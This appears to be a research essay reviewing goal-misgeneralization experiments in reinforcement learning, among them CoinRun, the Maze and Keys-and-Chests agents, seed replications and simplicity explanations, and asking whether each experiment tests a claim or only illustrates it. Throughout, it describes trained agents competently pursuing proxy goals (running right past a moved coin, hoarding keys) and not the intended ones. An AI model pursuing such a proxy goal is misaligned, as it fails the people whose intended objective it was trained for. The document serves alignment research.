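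Langosco and colleagues also draw a broader lesson, that training on a correct reward does not guarantee that the system will learn the intended goal, and CoinRun illustrates it. But the result doesn't help settle how much the lesson matters. One person might fear that goal misgeneralization will appear in powerful AI systems, while another thinks it is an artefact of toy levels in which the designers let two goals earn the same reward during training. If both expect the CoinRun agent to run right with probability 0.9, the likelihood ratio is $0.9/0.9 = 1$, and it would still be 1 after a thousand such agents.

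A single agent that learned the proxy would refute the view that a correct reward always produces the intended goal, even when training never distinguishes the two. But it is hard to see who would hold this view after noticing that training rewards both goals equally. The result is more likely to have surprised a researcher who had not thought about goals at all and expected the agent either to get the coin or to fail to act competently. CoinRun was a test for that researcher, who would have given the actual outcome a low probability. I think this is the best case for the experiments as persuasion, because the outsiders whom jbkjr and Langosco wanted to reach could have learned something from a result that insiders expected.

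### The gridworld

One experiment in the 2022 paper is an illustration in an even stricter sense, because no network learned anything in it. It came after the 2021 preprint and was meant to check the formal definition of goal misgeneralization. That definition relies on a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) for deciding whether a system's behaviour is better described as pursuing a goal or as following a rule.

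The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We predict the path of a falling stone from physics, but we predict the moves of a Go program by assuming that it is trying to win. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when they describe it as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by what it optimizes. They then ask how probable the observed behaviour is under each kind of description.

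In the version that Langosco and colleagues use, $\tau$ is the path that the system takes, $R$ is a possible goal and $d$ is a possible device. The path's probability under each kind of description is an average over all the candidates, weighted by how plausible each one was at the start (its prior, $\eta$):

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

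If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

By their definition, a policy misgeneralizes if it earns a low reward in the new situation and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its paths there.

The check uses a 20 by 20 grid on which the system can move up, down, left or right. The possible goals are reaching a particular accessible square or reaching the intended goal wherever it is, and all have equal weight. An agent usually makes a best move towards its goal but sometimes errs, and the calculation averages over every error rate from 0 to 1. A device has a fixed response to each combination of its last move and the kind of square ahead in that direction (empty, wall, start or goal), and it can err too.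 Because it has no information about its position on the grid, a device will usually be a poor explanation of a path that goes straight to one particular square.

The team then generated four types of path using rules they wrote for the purpose. In the table, a lower score means the description explains the path better.

| Type of path | How the team generated it | Agent score, $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | Device score, $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
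|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Shortest path to the goal, which is at its usual square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest path to the usual square, though the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random moves for 50 steps, unless the path crosses the one remembered route to the goal and follows it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

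The method classified all four as the team intended, though some verdicts were much firmer than others. If the logarithms are natural, the misgeneralizing path favours "agent" by about 8 million to 1, whereas the capability failure favours "device" by only about 14 to 1. Fifty random choices among four moves would score $50 \ln 4 \approx 69.3$, almost exactly the device score in the table. The method therefore seems to have found no useful rule in the capability failure's path, and it chose "device" because "agent" did slightly worse than random choice.

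This test checks that the formula can distinguish purposeful movement from aimless movement, at least in clear cases. Orseau and colleagues warn that with one choice of priors "everything may look like an agent", and a formula with that defect would have put the random path in the wrong class. The test is like putting a one-kilogram reference weight on a new scale. We expect the scale to read one kilogram, but the check is still useful because a different reading would show that the scale is faulty.

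The gridworld result cannot show that any trained system misgeneralizes. The team designed the second type of path to match what their maze agents had done, so the evidence that networks behave this way comes from the mazes. Under a weak form of the severity requirement in *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014), agreement with a claim is not evidence for it if the test would very probably have produced such good agreement even if the claim were false. The gridworld would have given the same 0.9999 even if every neural network ever trained had pursued the intended goal.

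The 0.9999 figure also doesn't separate misgeneralization from success, because the robust path has the same one. The reward does separate them, and the team could read it off because they had chosen the intended goal. The gridworld contains no borderline cases, such as an agent that collects keys and sometimes opens chests. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define a useful prior over goals and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. So in CoinRun, the judgement that the agent is pursuing the right-hand end still depends on watching what it does.

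### Whether a demonstration has to surprise anyone

Mary Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, offers one way to describe the difference between the gridworld and CoinRun. A mathematical model can "surprise" economists with consequences they didn't expect, but they can always trace those consequences back to what they put in. Experiments on people can also "confound" the experimenter by producing behaviour that existing theory cannot explain, but only if the design leaves participants free to behave in unexpected ways. If the rules determine everything, she argues, the experiment can neither confirm nor refute a theory.

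Her example is a classroom market that Edward Chamberlin ran in the 1940s. He gave students cards with the prices at which they could buy or sell, and let them bargain. Standard theory predicted an equilibrium price and number of sales, but the students made more sales at a lower average price. Chamberlin came to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium. If he had written rules that forced the students to trade at the equilibrium price, he would have got the predicted result and learned nothing about the theory.

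The gridworld is a model in Morgan's sense, since the team wrote the rules that produced the paths. CoinRun is closer to Chamberlin's classroom. The experimenters chose what the agent saw and what it was rewarded for, but nobody wrote its policy, so the experiment could have shown that the critic had guessed wrong about what the agent would learn.

CoinRun runs entirely inside a computer, so it could be called a simulation rather than an experiment. Emily Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, argues that this label doesn't settle how much we can learn from a study, and that simulations can surprise us too. She discusses twelve populations of bacteria that Richard Lenski's group had been breeding in flasks since 1988. After 10,000 generations, three of the populations had mutation rates about a hundred times higher than before, and researchers inferred that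 the same might happen in disease-causing bacteria outside the laboratory. Others used the same flasks to suggest an explanation for sudden changes in the fossil record. The inference to other bacteria extrapolates much less, even though both are based on the same flasks.

The CoinRun agent is a small network that learned an arcade game from pixels, so the result is direct evidence about networks of that kind. Applying it to much more capable systems requires a separate argument that they resemble the agent in the ways that matter.

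I don't think a demonstration needs to surprise anyone to clarify a concept. Sugden includes surprise in his definition of an exhibit, but exhibits in economics matter largely because they conflict with an accepted theory. To explain goal misgeneralization, we need a case that clearly fits the definition and similar cases that clearly don't, such as the agent that stops playing competently when the contrast changes. Maze II had the outcome that was hardest to guess in advance, but it is the least clear example of the failure because its intended goal is a stipulation. People explain the idea with CoinRun, even though its outcome was much easier to guess.

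## Whether the failure needs a perfect correlation

CoinRun's outcome was easy to guess because the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so the agent had no reason to prefer one to the other. If the failure depends on that perfect correlation, moving the coin in a few training levels should prevent the failure, and the critic is largely right. If the agent still runs past coins after training has begun to penalize it for doing so, the perfect correlation cannot be the whole cause. Several teams have tried this, and the results differ from game to game.

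### Moving some of the coins

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that differed only in how often the coin appeared at a random place during training (0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the time). They tested every agent on levels where the coin was always at a random place. They counted a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck, and a failure of objective if it missed the coin and reached the end of the level.

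Objective failures became rarer as the share of levels with randomly placed coins grew, and much of the improvement came at small shares. In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi read the chart as showing that randomizing the coin in 2% of levels cut these failures to about a third. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later wrote that 2% "prevents" the failure in CoinRun, which slightly overstates a drop of two-thirds.

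This is good evidence for the critic, because randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels penalizes an agent very lightly for ignoring it. In the retraining that *CoinRun* describes, an agent that behaved much as if it ignored the coin still collected it in about 59% of random-coin levels, because it ran into the coin on the way. If 2% of the training levels are random-coin levels, an agent that ignores the coin completely misses at most $0.02 \times 0.41$, or about 0.008, of the available coins. That is less than one coin per hundred levels, and the training algorithm still responded to it.

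But 2% is still a lot of practice, about 4 million of the 200 million time steps if random-coin levels last as long as the others. These levels are also exactly the same kind as the test levels, so the success of an agent trained on them doesn't show how it would handle a situation that training never contained.

### The invisible coin

Even the agents that had never seen a randomly placed coin in training missed it less often than a policy that cannot see coins would. Langosco and colleagues used that policy's failure rate as their baseline and did not explain the gap.

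The retraining in *CoinRun*, which attributed a similar surplus to better survival, shows how small the surplus was. The trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. With that many levels, luck in the choice of levels cannot explain the gap. In one recorded level, though, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

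The same study had an agent that did seek coins. The company Aligned AI had trained it with its own proprietary method, and it collected 71.70%. The standard agent's improvement over running blindly was less than a quarter as large as this agent's.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, as a member of their team confirmed to the researchers at Aligned AI. Better survival explains their result only if their imaginary policy played worse than the trained agent. If it played just as well but couldn't see coins, a weak attraction to the coin becomes more likely. Deaths could also matter, because an agent that dies on the way counts as a capability failure and can't go on to miss the coin and reach the end. A weak attraction would count slightly against the critic's argument, because the reward gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the wall beside it.

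### Cheese near the corner

In Maze I, Langosco and colleagues weakened the correlation differently. They trained a series of mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around the upper right corner, and varied the size of the region from 1 (the corner alone) to 16. They then tested the mice on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The mice kept relying on location until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. One of the regions was 5 by 5, the setting used to train a network whose behaviour other researchers later tried to predict.

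With a 5 by 5 region, the failure only appears to survive a broken correlation. A mouse that goes to the corner square and stops there will often miss the cheese, so training penalizes this simplest proxy. But a slightly more complicated rule, "head for the upper right and take the cheese when it is near", still collects every piece of cheese in training. It fails only when the cheese is outside the region, which happens only in the test. Each larger region removes one proxy and leaves another that is perfectly correlated with the intended goal, until the region fills the maze.

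The critic can therefore say that the team never removed the perfect correlation. But if adding variety keeps leaving a new proxy behind, perfect correlations are much more ordinary than the case of a coin that always stands next to a wall, and harder to blame on the experimenters.

adamShimi had a suggestion about how much correction an agent needs. He thought that finding the corner of a maze was a much more complex rule than always moving right, so the gap in complexity between the proxy and the intended goal might be smaller in the maze. If a smaller gap meant that fewer well-chosen examples would correct the agent, the mouse should have been easier to correct than the CoinRun agent. He noticed himself that CoinRun fitted this idea badly, since its gap was potentially large and yet very few examples were enough.

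### Keys and Chests

Keys and Chests never had a perfect correlation, and jbkjr and Langosco distinguish it from their other experiments for that reason. Only opening chests earns reward, and opening each one uses up a key. The training mazes had two chests for every key, while the test mazes had two keys for every chest.

When keys are scarce, the number of chests an agent can open depends on how many keys it finds, so an agent that mostly pursues keys does well. In the test mazes, half the keys are useless, but the trained agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it tried to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode on this while chests remained unopened.

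Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned this proxy because it is less sparse than the intended goal. An agent has to pick up a key before it can open a chest, so early in training it will pick up keys more often than it opens chests. The training algorithm also gives some of the credit for opening a chest to the actions that led up to it, including picking up the key. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing how common keys are while holding everything else fixed.

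Training did penalize the agent for its interest in keys, and an example shows by how much. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own version of the game, with 3 keys and 10 chests in the training-type levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test-type levels. An agent can open at most three chests in either. If it opens them at steps $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, its return is

$$\gamma^{s_1-1} + \gamma^{s_2-1} + \gamma^{s_3-1},$$

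where the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.999 and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. The step counts in the table are invented.

| Level | What the agent does | Steps at which it opens chests | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | Opens a chest whenever it has a key | 8, 25, 50 | 2.92 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | Collects all the keys first | 44, 47, 50 | 2.87 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | Opens a chest whenever it has a key | 10, 25, 40 | 2.93 |
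| 10 keys, 3 chests | Collects every key before the last chest, just in time | 10, 25, 120 | 2.86 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | Does the same but runs out of time | 10, 25, never | 1.97 |

Collecting the keys first lowers the return by about 2% on the training-type level. On the test-type level, it lowers the return by 2.5% if the agent finishes in time and by about a third if it doesn't. So an agent that picks up a few spare keys on a short level is hardly pursuing the wrong goal in any alarming sense. The serious losses come from running out of time or chasing the inventory.

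Langosco and colleagues' chart of average reward shows that their agent did much worse in the test than in training. The size of that drop is hard to interpret without knowing how many chests a perfect agent could have opened in each kind of maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the maximum at three.

The agent failed even though training had penalized the proxy, so the failure doesn't require a perfect correlation. But the penalty was small, and a critic can reasonably ask how small it has to be for the failure to occur.

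### How rare the telling levels can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can accept a policy that misgeneralizes badly whenever $\alpha$, the share of distinguishing levels in training, is no larger than $\varepsilon$, the amount by which training lets a policy's average return fall short of the best.

The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy optimally on every level, and on distinguishing levels it does so in a way that loses more than $C$ of the intended return. On other levels it loses nothing, because the best policies for the proxy there are also best for the intended goal. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so the policy loses at most 1 on any level. Since a share $\alpha$ of training levels is distinguishing, its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is no more than $\varepsilon$. In deployment that share is $\beta$, so its average loss is more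 than $\beta C$.

For example, suppose 1% of training levels and all deployment levels are distinguishing, training accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best, and $C$ is 0.3. The policy is then within 0.01 of perfect in training but more than 0.3 short in deployment.

The same arithmetic gives a limit in the other direction. The policy loses more than $\alpha C$ in training, so training precise enough to detect a loss of that size will reject it. When $\varepsilon$ is between $\alpha C$ and $\alpha$, the outcome depends on the details of the levels. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ from a training run, so experiments have to show how rare distinguishing levels must be before a real network fails.

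Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained agents on three small grid games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Cheese in the Corner resembles Maze I, with the cheese usually in the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. The third game is their version of Keys and Chests. The table gives results for standard training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture. The last column assumes that each of the 256 parallel copies of the game got one new level every 128 steps, as the published settings suggest.

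| Game | Share of distinguishing levels at which standard training stopped failing | Distinguishing levels met in training at that share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | About 156,000 |
| Cheese on a Dish | 1% | About 16,000 |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | About 310,000 |

At lower shares of distinguishing levels, the agents kept their skills. They did well on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels they scored highly on the proxy, for instance by reaching the corner. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse trained with 1% distinguishing levels still misgeneralized after seeing about 16,000 mazes with the cheese outside the corner.

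The team tested one trained mouse from each setting with the cheese at 122 different positions in a single maze. The mice did well at gradually more positions as training included more distinguishing levels, though some had "blind spots" where they did badly. In a further experiment, the distinguishing levels placed the cheese only within a region near the corner, and standard training got low returns whatever the size of the region.

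More training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, when distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of the training levels, the failure gradually disappeared as training continued past 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, because longer training should reduce $\varepsilon$. The paper's alternative method seeks out levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible score. When distinguishing levels were even rarer, 1,500 million steps without this method did not match what it mostly achieved in 200 million.

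Cheese on a Dish also shows that the failure depends on more than the share of distinguishing levels. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking one kind of object. The designers gave the cheese one grid and the dish six identical ones, so that the dish would be easier to learn and the failure clearer. With only one grid for the dish, standard training was somewhat robust even at small shares, and extra grids made it significantly more prone to fail.

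The designers had again made the failure more likely, this time through what the agent sees. But the extra grids did not change the reward or the correlation between cheese and dish, so they would have made no difference if the correlation alone had determined the outcome.

### Nearly built in

The critic's original argument assumed an exact tie in reward between the proxy and the intended goal, but Keys and Chests and the rare-level experiments show that the failure doesn't need one. A weaker premise fits them better: an agent that pursues the proxy earns almost the same reward, and the difference is too small for training to correct. With that premise, the critic can say that the failures were nearly built in, which is a fair description of all these experiments.

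With the weaker premise, though, the critic can no longer predict the result from the percentage of distinguishing levels alone. The percentage needed to correct the failure depends on the learning method and the game, and it varies widely. At 2%, the CoinRun agent had mostly stopped running past the coin, but the mouse in Cheese in the Corner needed about 10%.

Some of that spread may come from differences between the games. A CoinRun agent that ignores the coin still touches it more than half the time. That should weaken the penalty for ignoring it, yet CoinRun needed fewer corrections. The two teams also used different observations, training settings and measures of failure, so the comparison is rough.

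An experimenter who wants a test rather than an illustration would learn the most near these thresholds. With no distinguishing levels, almost everyone expects the CoinRun agent to run right. At 2% or 5%, one person might reasonably expect thousands of corrections to be enough, while another might expect the network to treat them as noise, so the result would support one view over the other.

The experimenters still chose which correlation to weaken in every case. Shah and colleagues propose a more systematic study that would vary, at test time, features that stay fixed in training and estimate what fraction of them lead to goal misgeneralization. Its results would also include harmless features, which a search for good examples tends to leave out.

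## Which goal the agents learned, and why

When enough training levels separate the two goals, the reward determines which one the agent learns. When too few do, defenders of the experiments say that the learner determines it. In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco wrote that when the training reward has no straightforward generalization, the way the agent's objective carries over to new situations "is determined by its inductive biases". On this view, the experimenters make the reward fit both goals equally well, and the network and its training algorithm determine which one the agent learns. Nobody can therefore infer the learned goal from the levels or the reward alone.

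*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had already made this point about image classifiers. A small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons by the object's location, and it fell to random guessing once location no longer indicated the answer. The paper calls the difference between this shortcut and the intended rule, using shape, "not something a neural network can possibly infer from the training data". A critic can accept this and conclude that the data built in the failure. A defender would add that the data cannot explain why the network used location, since shape would have worked just as well in training.

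Training several agents with the same procedure and reward, and varying only the random elements of each run, would test the defenders' reply directly. If the design determined the outcome, all the agents should learn the same goal.

### A hundred agents that differ only in their seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, did this for Maze II, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line. They began with the original code and settings, but a single run took about 40 hours on a graphics processor, so they built a simpler maze:

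- The maze was always 5 by 5 squares. The original ranged from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25.
- It had no dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other.
- They redrew the line and the gem in pure colours, so that a yellow line and a yellow gem were exactly the same yellow.
- In the test, touching either object ended the episode.

A training run now took about 40 minutes, and the first agent they trained went for the yellow gem, as the original had.

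They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, for 10 million steps each, varying only the random seed. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the generated training levels. Every agent played the same 1,000 new levels. The researchers measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other, and skill by how long it took. A trained agent took 4 steps on average, and a random one took 96. Since an agent sometimes walks over one object on its way to another, they also tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching one object first 80% of the time as a full preference.

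Most of the 100 agents kept their skills and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several equally skilled agents had no preference. This is compatible with Langosco and colleagues' report of consistent behavior across seeds, because a small sample can easily include no agents from the minority. If 5 agents in 100 lacked the preference, three training runs would all produce agents with it about 86% of the time.

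The next test replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents now preferred the line to the yellow gem, while others still went for the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost their skills. The training had not changed, but a population that had seemed to follow colour now seemed divided between colour and shape.

### Red, green and blue

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to the form in which the agent receives its picture. It gets three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is high in the red grid and the green grid and absent from the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line by using either red or green, and the reward is the same whichever it uses. On a plain black background, the two kinds of agent would have this to go on in the tests:

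| Grid the agent relies on | Red line against yellow gem | Green line against yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both objects show up | Only the gem shows up |
| Green | Only the gem shows up | Both objects show up |

An agent that relies on the red grid cannot see a green line, so it goes to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that chose the green line were the ones that relied on the green grid. The table doesn't fully explain that choice. If both objects are equally bright in the green grid, something else must make the agents prefer the line, probably its familiar shape.

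By the same reasoning, agents that rely on the red grid should often have chosen the red line, but few did in the first test. The researchers suspected that the patterned backgrounds were responsible, since their colours are unevenly spread over the three grids. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results of the red and green tests were much more alike, which somewhat supports this explanation. Grey backgrounds also removed the difference, though more agents lost their skills with them.

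Ramanauskas and Şimşek could now check the account agent by agent. An agent that relies on the green grid should prefer both a green line and the yellow gem to a red line. The agents split about evenly between the red and green lines, and many had no strong preference. Across agents, the preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference between the yellow gem and the red line ($R^2 = 0.56$). Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the relationship reasonably strong but weaker than they had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well.

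Another of their results doesn't fit. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, and expected no misgeneralization because red shows up in only one grid. Given a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued the line and about half the gem. Both objects show up in the red grid, and only the line has the familiar shape, so the agents that chose the gem must have been responding to something else. Perhaps they avoided the yellow line because it contains green, which their goal never had. The researchers say they cannot explain the result.

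### One agent in 512

White shows up in all three grids, so a network has more ways to find a white line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line and tested each with 11 pairs of objects, using 1,000 levels per pair. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Two agents seemed to ignore blue and did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one. Another strongly preferred purple lines and did worse than random movement when both lines were a single pure colour.

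The researchers searched the results of 512 agents for oddities with several outlier-detection tools, so they were bound to find some. One agent preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, which they attributed to statistical noise because the preferences were slight. A strong preference across 1,000 levels is much harder to dismiss as noise. Someone who trained only ten agents would have had about a 2% chance of getting one like Agent-439.

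These experiments are the best evidence for the defenders' reply, because one procedure and one reward produced competent agents that pursue different things. But they also show that "a fact about the learner" can mean a fact about most networks trained this way, such as the preference for a yellow gem over a red line, or a fact about a single run, such as whether an agent relied mainly on red or on green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the choice between red and green arbitrary. Neither finding supports a general statement that networks prefer colour to shape, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* reports that shape outweighed colour in a 2026 set of maze agents.

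### What the original agent could see

While reproducing Maze II, Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed a flaw in how it shows the maze to the agent. The game draws a picture of 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent, so in the largest mazes a whole square is only two or three pixels across. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The original red line also had a few yellow pixels on it.

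They conclude that the original colour result is "relatively weak", since half the time the agent could not see the red line it was supposedly rejecting. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If the two objects vanish independently, both are visible in 40% of mazes, only the gem in another 40%, only the line in 10%, and neither in 10%. The calculation also assumes that when only one object is visible the agent goes to it, and that otherwise it is equally likely to reach either first.

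| What the agent does when it can see both | How often it reaches the gem first |
|---|---|
| Always takes the line | 45% |
| Chooses at random | 65% |
| Always takes the gem | 85% |

The 89% that Langosco and colleagues reported is close to the last row, though the comparison is only approximate because their trials left out some mazes. The hidden lines probably do not explain the whole preference, but they would have made even an agent with no preference appear to have one, so the 89% is a poor measure of how strong the preference was. In the simplified maze, both objects were visible in every level and most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line, so hidden lines do not explain that result.

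The critic is partly right, because this flaw in the design did produce some of the original result. But the designers did not introduce the flaw on purpose, and a critic who reasoned only about rewards would have missed it too.

### The actor and the value head

CoinRun provides a different kind of evidence, because a single training run produced two proxies. The agent's network has two outputs, or heads, on a shared body. The policy head, or actor, chooses the next action. The value head, or critic, estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current position. During training, the algorithm uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The agent does not use this estimate when it acts, so the two heads can disagree.

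jbkjr and Langosco first looked at the value head with tools that Jacob Hilton and colleagues had built for a CoinRun agent. On ordinary levels, the tools had shown the value head responding to the coin. On levels with a moved coin, it generally no longer did. A second analysis, of which features in the picture the network detects, was inconclusive. The clearest evidence came from following the value estimate through one whole run, where it rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view than it did for the coin.

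For the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues measured this more carefully by comparing average value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels most affected the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although they caution that the maps alone cannot rule out some influence from the coin.

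They then made the end wall permeable. If the actor and the value head had learned the same goal, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it after passing through. Instead, it kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the value estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin stands in training. They describe the actor as having learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

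The 114 cases are arrivals at the wall, not separate training runs. The agent also could never have visited the far side of the wall in training, because touching the coin ends the level. It may have no goal there in any useful sense and may just keep pressing the button that has always worked. That would still be a different rule from "go to the wall", and this experiment separates the two.

A critic might object that the heads were bound to learn different things because they have different jobs. An earlier paper, *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (February 2021), supports this objection. It argued that predicting value accurately requires information that choosing good actions does not, and that a network which shares one body between the two tasks may come to rely on spurious correlations. It also found that agents trained on more levels generalized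 better but predicted value less accurately.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* by giving the actor and the critic separate networks and measuring what each one encoded. In agents trained on Procgen games, separating the networks reduced the actor's information about the current training level by 20% and increased the critic's by 35%. One of their examples is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line, whose actor only needs to distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject.

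In CoinRun, this suggests that the actor could do well by pressing right almost everywhere, while the value head needed a sign that the reward was near, and the end wall is a good one. This is plausible, but Langosco and colleagues used a shared body, so the measurements of Garcin and colleagues do not apply directly. Even if the heads generally differ, it does not follow that one will learn "right" and the other "wall".

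### Explanations that came after the result

When jbkjr and Langosco presented the CoinRun and Maze I results, they hypothesized that the agents had learned whatever took the simplest actions. Their later test with a permeable wall supports this for CoinRun, because the actor followed a direction and not a landmark.

But the coin is simple too. jbkjr and Langosco describe it as a simple feature of the agent's input, since it is yellow and looks the same in every level. If the agent had pursued the coin wherever it was, someone could have explained that just as well by saying that networks learn simple visible features. Simplicity could therefore have explained either goal, depending on whether we look at actions or appearance, and only the result showed which mattered more.

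A more general account did exist beforehand. The 2021 paper lists conditions, adapted from 2019 work by Hubinger and colleagues, that make an agent more likely to learn a proxy: the proxy is simpler than the true reward, it yields reward more often, or the true reward is hard to predict without it. The paper also suggests that a larger network may be less prone to the failure when the true reward is hard to predict. But it doesn't rank the conditions, so an experimenter can usually find one that fits whichever goal the agent learned. For Keys and Chests, the researchers chose the second condition, again after they had seen the result.

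*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), a later maze study, also reports that the agent always learned a location rather than a feature of the goal, whatever the training method. It offers three possible reasons: a rule based on position may be simpler to learn, the goal may not stand out enough, or the agent's input may contain clearer information about position. Making the goal more conspicuous would help if the second reason is right, but might do nothing if the first is. The star and moon classifier also relied on location, even though it made no movements, so simplicity of action is less convincing as a general explanation.

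The explanation with the best independent support, mentioned by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, is that agents can be expected to prefer colour because they observe it directly but have to learn shape. A version of this argument was published before any of the maze experiments. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) found that networks favoured a low-level cue over a more abstract one when both were equally present. The abstract cue, a set of symbols, also took by far the longest to learn on its own.

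Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested the idea more thoroughly. They trained networks on images in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the correct label perfectly, much as the coin was always at the end of the level. When they then tested the networks on images in which the cues disagreed, three very different kinds of network all relied on colour far more than on the other cues, and the ranking of cues held over ten random starting points. When the researchers removed colour, the networks relied on size.

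They also measured how complex each cue was without reference to which one the networks had chosen. For each cue, they looked for the smallest network of a given type that could learn its labels with under 1% error:

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

This order closely matches the networks' preferences. Measuring complexity this way defines "simple" independently of which goal the network learned. The explanation of CoinRun lacks such a definition because Langosco and colleagues didn't measure how complex "go right" and "go to the coin" are for their network.

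This evidence has two limits. The networks classify images and do not act. The paper also appeared in October 2021, a few months after jbkjr and Langosco reported that their agent chose a yellow star over a red gem. It came before the published version of Maze II with the yellow line, but nobody presented that experiment as a test of the paper's findings.

The simplicity account fits the replication by Ramanauskas and Şimşek better than it first appears to. If colour is simpler than shape, most agents should find the yellow line by colour. But finding it in the red grid is about as simple as finding it in the green grid, so the random seed can determine which grid an agent uses. The even split among agents trained on a red line is harder to explain by simplicity.

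### Can anyone guess the goal?

By November 2022 people were asking whether this could work in advance. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* summarizes a conversation between two participants at a summer school, Julian and Stefan, about whether training favours simple goals. They noted that the CoinRun agent had learned "go to the end of the level", which is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". For Monster Gridworld they listed five goals, two of which, collecting only apples and collecting only shields, would fail in training. Of the other three, the agent seemed to have learned the simplest, which was to collect both apples and shields whether or not any monsters were left.

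They argue from the geometry of parameter space, which has one dimension for each of a network's parameters. If a goal requires fixing only one parameter in a three-dimensional space, the networks with that goal form a surface, and if it requires fixing two, they form a line. A training algorithm that wanders through the space is more likely to hit a surface than a line, so training should produce simple goals, which fix fewer parameters, more often.

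Their CoinRun comparison shows how easily such a guess can go wrong. "Go to the coin" also succeeds on every training level, but it isn't on their list. It looks about as short as "go to the end", and the rule only seemed to predict the outcome because the alternative they wrote down had an extra clause. The number of words in a description is a poor guide to how many parameters a network needs.

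Julian and Stefan proposed several experiments that they said they had no time to run. One was to disturb a trained network's parameters at random, retrain it, and see what it ends up doing. Scimeca and colleagues had done this with their classifiers the year before. Networks that started near a solution based on colour went back to colour even after large disturbances, while those that started near one based on shape, size or orientation drifted to colour as the disturbances grew. These results match the geometrical argument's prediction, though they cover only classifiers. Julian and Stefan also suggested training a few hundred randomly initialized networks and examining how the solutions are distributed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later did something close to that with agents, although they compared the agents' behaviour and not their parameters, and found several solutions instead of a single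 simplest one.

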